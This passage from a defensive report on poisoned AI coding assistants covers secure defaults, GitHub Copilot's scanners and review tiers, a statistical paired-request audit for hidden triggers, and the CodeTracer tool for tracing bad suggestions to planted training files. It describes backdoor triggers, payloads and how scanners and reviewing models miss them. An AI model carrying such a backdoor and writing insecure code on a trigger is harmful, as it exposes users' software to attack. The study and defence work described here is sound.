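Checks on the training data are the most likely to matter for a poisoned file that entered through public code, but only the model's developer can run them. Scanners for finished models have mostly been tested on models whose attackers controlled the fine-tuning or edited the weights. Nobody has shown that these scanners would detect the effects of a few hundred planted files after all the later stages of training.

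GitHub can inspect the training data for the Copilot models it trains itself, but for the others it would probably have to rely on the developers' checks, as a customer would.

The Kimi models are a partial exception because Moonshot publishes their weights. A Copilot customer with enough computing power could download a Kimi model and scan it. She would still have to trust that GitHub runs the same weights in Copilot, since it sends her only suggestions.

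## Checking suggestions, auditing from outside and tracing the source

Most Copilot customers can inspect a suggestion but not the training data or weights behind it. Checks on the code work the same way whether ECB mode came from a planted file, a hidden comment in the context or an old tutorial. A customer who suspects the assistant can send it matched requests and look for differences in its answers that have no good explanation. If the customer finds one, the vendor may be able to trace the suggestion to the training files that led to it.

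### Defences that work whatever the cause

Software libraries can make the secure choice the default. Python disables the option behind command injection by default, which protected most of the unaided developers in the study by Oh and colleagues. A secure default protects against suggestions that leave out a security setting, but it doesn't stop a payload that turns the dangerous option on. That payload must include the option in the code, however, where a reviewer or scanner can find it.

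A company can also take choices such as the cipher mode away from the assistant. Suppose its security team writes a function `encrypt(message, key)` that always uses a sound mode and creates the random block itself. The team adds a rule that rejects any other file that imports the cipher library, so a suggestion that bypasses the function fails the build even if nobody recognises what is wrong with it. Similar functions could handle password storage and database queries. The rule needs exceptions, such as for a program that has to read old files in ECB. This approach also can't prevent mistakes in the company's own logic, such as an administrator's page that anyone can open.

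Security tests can catch some of those mistakes. A test for the Flask routine that serves images would request a file outside the image folder and pass only if the server refused. Once written, the test runs on every later change, including an agent's. A person or a different model should write the tests, because an agent that overlooks a danger in its code will probably overlook it in its tests too.

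Static analysis covers more code for less work, but attackers can prepare for it. Gao and colleagues ran CodeQL on planted training files for one weakness, the unsafe rendering of web templates. CodeQL missed between 47% and 100% of the files, depending on the attack. A language model looking for suspicious files missed between 62% and 89%. These rates don't apply to scans of suggestions, because some attacks hide the payload in the training files and the model then writes it out openly.

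A second model can review the code after the scanner. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes GitHub's test of this idea. On a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%. Two reviewers that each caught 61.3% and made independent mistakes would together catch 85%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single model had the whole budget to itself, but the gap suggests that reviewing models miss many of the same bugs.

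The way a tool combines reviews also affects whether it catches a payload. Copilot's cheapest review tier publishes a comment only if enough of its four reviewers report the same problem. This reduces false alarms, but if most of the reviewers ran on a poisoned model, the tool could discard a correct warning from the one that detected the payload. A team worried about poisoning should have a person check any security problem that even one reviewer reports.

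### GitHub's documented checks and their measured effect

GitHub's documentation describes more checks for agents than for inline suggestions. GitHub says in its *Application card* for inline suggestions that its content filter detects and blocks "harmful or offensive content, or insecure code". An older version of GitHub's Trust Center described an AI-based system that blocked common insecure patterns, such as hard-coded credentials, before the user saw them. GitHub doesn't publish the share of insecure suggestions that the filter blocks, and its 2023 filter didn't stop the XOXO attack.

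GitHub also lists code vulnerability among its safety evaluations but gives no results. When it updates the base model or significantly changes the sources of training data, it tests the new model with requests meant to provoke insecure code and compares the answers with those of the model in use. People then review any decline. This could reveal a model that had become generally worse. It would probably miss a trigger that isn't in the test requests, and it would show no decline if the model in use already had the same planted bias. GitHub tells users that they assume all risks from security vulnerabilities in the generated code.

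Copilot's cloud agent, which works on a task and then opens a pull request, has had automatic checks since October 2025. According to GitHub's announcement, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), CodeQL scans the agent's new code, and other tools look for exposed passwords and compare new packages with a database of known security problems. Copilot code review then reviews the code, and the agent tries to fix whatever these checks find. The package check should catch malware that has already been reported, but it may miss a package that an attacker has just registered under an invented name, because the package may not be in the database yet.

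These checks are free and on by default. In March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn individual checks off, for example if CodeQL takes too long (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). In June, it extended the security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex. GitHub also requires a person to review and merge the cloud agent's pull requests, and the user who asked for the change can't approve it.

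Other checks run only when someone starts them. Developers can type `/security-review` to have Copilot examine changes on their own machine. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), a newer scanner uses an agent to look for weaknesses that CodeQL's rules miss. An organisation has to enable it, and a user has to start each scan, which stops after a fixed time. A more thorough version, Deep Scan, is still in private preview.

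GitHub has published little about how well any of this works against insecure suggestions. Its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) says the agent checks have prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how many changes they checked or how many weaknesses they missed. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports GitHub's count of more than 200 million vulnerabilities detected from January to October 2026. That count shows that people use the scanners a lot, but it can't show what share of weaknesses the scanners find.

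The figures for code review are more informative:

| Review tier | Reviewers | Issues caught, by GitHub's estimate | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one to check their findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one to check and combine their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about forty times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more. GitHub tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, but Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the tiers may not have been tested on equally difficult code.

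The figures cover bugs in general, and a planted weakness may be harder to find than an average bug. GitHub developed the tiers using a benchmark that *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as a collection of representative pull requests. GitHub could measure protection against poisoning by adding known payloads to such pull requests, and include secure versions to reveal false alarms.

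People still have to check what these tools report. Help Net Security describes a study of networking software in which automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible vulnerabilities. Researchers then spent about 80 hours checking them and confirmed 99.

### A paired-request audit

A customer needs only a subscription to look for planted bias in a closed assistant. She can send pairs of requests that differ in one feature that shouldn't affect security, such as the company's name, the comment at the top of the file or a date. Replacing the feature is better than deleting it, because deleting a comment also changes the file's length and layout. She could replace the real company name with an invented one of similar length, and the comment with a paraphrase.

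She sends each version several times because the assistant's answers vary by chance. She should start a new session for each request so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and send the requests in random order so that a model update halfway through affects both versions about equally. The requests should also go through Copilot itself, not straight to the underlying model, because Copilot adds its own context.

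The auditor then runs functional and security tests on every answer and counts the answers that work but are insecure. If she scored only security, a company name that made the model write broken code could look like evidence of an attack. She should also record how many answers fail the functional tests, because a feature that changes this number may also change how secure the remaining answers appear.

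Suppose she chooses 12 coding situations, such as serving images and setting up a cipher, and 10 features to vary. That makes 120 pairs. With 10 answers to each version, the audit takes 2,400 requests. If she accepted a 5% false-alarm rate for each pair, a clean assistant would produce about six suspicious pairs by chance. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable rate by the number of comparisons:

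$$\frac{0.05}{120} \approx 0.0004.$$

In the image-serving task, 9 of 10 answers work but are insecure with the company's real terms-of-use comment, compared with 1 of 10 with a paraphrase. If the comment made no difference, the ten insecure answers would be spread at random over the twenty requests. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}} \approx 0.0011.$$

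Even this striking difference is not significant after the correction. Another pair, which differs only in the date, splits five to none. Its p-value of 0.03 would look significant if she had tested only that pair.

She follows up only the ten pairs with the largest differences, which takes fewer requests than getting more answers to all 120. For each pair, she takes ten new files from the same coding situation, because more answers from the original file would only show that the comment matters in that file. She requests five answers to each version of each file, for another 1,000 requests. Because the data are new and there are now ten comparisons, the threshold rises to 0.005.

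This time, the real comment produces more insecure answers than the paraphrase in all ten files. If it made no difference and no file gave a tie, the chance of all ten pointing the same way would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002,$$

which passes. The date now makes the code worse in four files, better in four and no different in two, so she drops it.

Next, she tries the confirmed pair on other models in Copilot and compares the results with any she kept from earlier versions. If every model reacts to the comment, they may have learned the connection from the same public code. If only one does, and only since its last update, she can give the vendor a specific change to investigate. Neither result would show whether someone planted the bias, because accidental biases can also depend on odd details, and several developers may have trained on the same planted files.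 Vendors withdraw models quickly, so a customer who wants to compare versions has to save answers before she suspects anything.

The list of features is the weakest part of the audit because the customer has to guess what the trigger might be. She can guess less by starting with her company's own files and replacing everything that identifies the company at once. The XOXO experiments showed that new names alone can change the security of the generated code, so she should make several anonymised copies with different names. If the original files were no different from 19 such copies, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing more insecure code than any of the copies. She can then search for the trigger by restoring half of the original details at a time. If one of 64 details is the trigger, she will find it in six rounds, provided that each round uses enough answers to give a clear result.

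Even a careful audit would miss many triggers. A trigger based on coding style, as in *Poison with Style*, could remain after the auditor replaced every name and comment, so both versions would set it off. The audit would also miss a trigger that needs two details if the test files contain only one of them, or a trigger based on a year the auditor didn't try. It can't find a payload in a coding situation she didn't test, or a weakness for which she has no security test. It would also miss small effects. If a trigger doubled the rate of insecure code from 10% to 20%, she would expect one insecure answer in ten without the trigger and two in ten with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in so few answers. A model may also behave differently on the auditor's machine and the user's. In *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), an altered model wrote vulnerable code in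 49% of tests on the targeted hardware and 16% on the auditor's.

### Tracing a suggestion to its training files

If the audit turns up a suspicious suggestion, the vendor can look for the training files that caused it. CodeTracer, a tool by Gao and colleagues, does this in three stages. In the first stage, GPT-4.1 reads the request and the bad suggestion and writes a structured description of the fault, including why it is dangerous and how else a programmer might write it.

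The second stage narrows the search. A small model called UniXcoder converts the insecure snippet $c$ and each function $d_i$ in a training file $d$ into lists of numbers, written $f(c)$ and $f(d_i)$, which are similar when the code is similar. The file's score is that of its best-matching function:

$$H(c, d) = \max_i \, \mathrm{sim}\big(f(c), f(d_i)\big).$$

A planted function can therefore stand out even in a long file of harmless code. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. In the last stage, GPT-4.1 compares each file with the description and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

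The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. In each main test, CodeTracer searched a smaller set of 80,000 clean files and usually 20 planted ones. It missed no more than 3% of the planted files, took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents per suggestion. When the researchers removed the files it identified, the attack success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. With 8 million clean files, CodeTracer still missed at most 2% of the planted ones.

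Knowing about a specific bad suggestion makes the search far easier. Without the description from the first stage, CodeTracer missed between 31% and 51% of the planted files for the template weakness. The researchers also tried two attacks designed with full knowledge of the tool. The miss rate was 5% for the attack on the search and 2% for the attack on GPT-4.1's judgement.

The three weaknesses in the tests were unsafe template rendering, disabled certificate checks and servers that accept connections from every network. *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (Help Net Security) points out that all three are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files contain enough similar code. The clean files came from real repositories and probably contained some such code, but the researchers don't report how much. CodeTracer wrongly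 flagged 25 to 72 clean files per test. Some of these files may contain programmers' honest mistakes, such as a test script that skips the certificate check.

CodeTracer looks for files that contain the same fault, regardless of who wrote them or why. The researchers tested it only on suggestions caused by poisoning. If a vendor used it on an accidental ECB suggestion, it would presumably return files by people who had innocently used ECB. The result would help the vendor clean its training data but wouldn't show that anyone had planted the files. Gao and colleagues also warn that an attacker could submit false reports, and suggest having a person check each report first.

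### What vendors could disclose and log

To repeat a suspicious request, an investigator needs the exact model version, everything the assistant sent to the model, and the suggestion it returned. Copilot's cloud agent already keeps part of this record. It signs its commits, names the developer who requested the work as co-author, and links each commit message to a log of its session. A company that learned a model was faulty could use these records to find the changes the agent made while that model was in use. The assistants in Štorek and colleagues' 2025 survey gave users no such log.

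Storage would be manageable. If 1,000 developers each saw 500 suggestions a day, and each request with its suggestion took up 20 kilobytes, the log would grow by 10 gigabytes a day. Privacy is the harder problem. The log would hold much of the company's source code and any passwords the assistant had read, so an attacker who stole it would gain more than they could from most poisoned suggestions.

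The customer could keep the log on its own servers and delete it after a few months, though an insecure line may go unnoticed for years. A smaller record could hold only the model version, the time, the accepted suggestion and references to the file versions that the assistant read. The company could then rebuild most of the context from its project history, apart from unsaved edits and chat messages. Customers already faced a similar choice when Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in Copilot in November. GitHub (2026) noted that the model requires data retention by default, and kept the model off for business customers until their administrators enabled it.

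To investigate attacks itself, the vendor would have to keep the exact training files for every model version and a record of their sources. This is relatively easy for public repositories. Keeping the code snippets that GitHub now collects from individual subscribers is more sensitive, because the vendor would hold private code for longer to investigate attacks that may never happen.

Publishing a full list of training repositories would let outsiders search for planted files, but it would also reveal commercially valuable data choices to competitors. An attacker could use the list to see which repositories are worth targeting and whether her own were included. A vendor could instead offer a search service that returns only the number of training files containing a given string, such as a customer's internal comment. An attacker could search for her own files this way too, so the vendor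 might limit the service to verified customers or let an independent auditor search on their behalf under a confidentiality agreement.

Other disclosures would reveal much less. GitHub could publish the results of its code-vulnerability evaluations, including the number of requests and the false-alarm rate, while keeping the requests secret. It could announce every change to the model behind inline suggestions, so that customers know when to repeat an audit. It could also keep withdrawn models available for a year or two, so that investigators can repeat suspicious requests. Keeping them available would take computing power, and GitHub would need permission from other companies to do this with their models.
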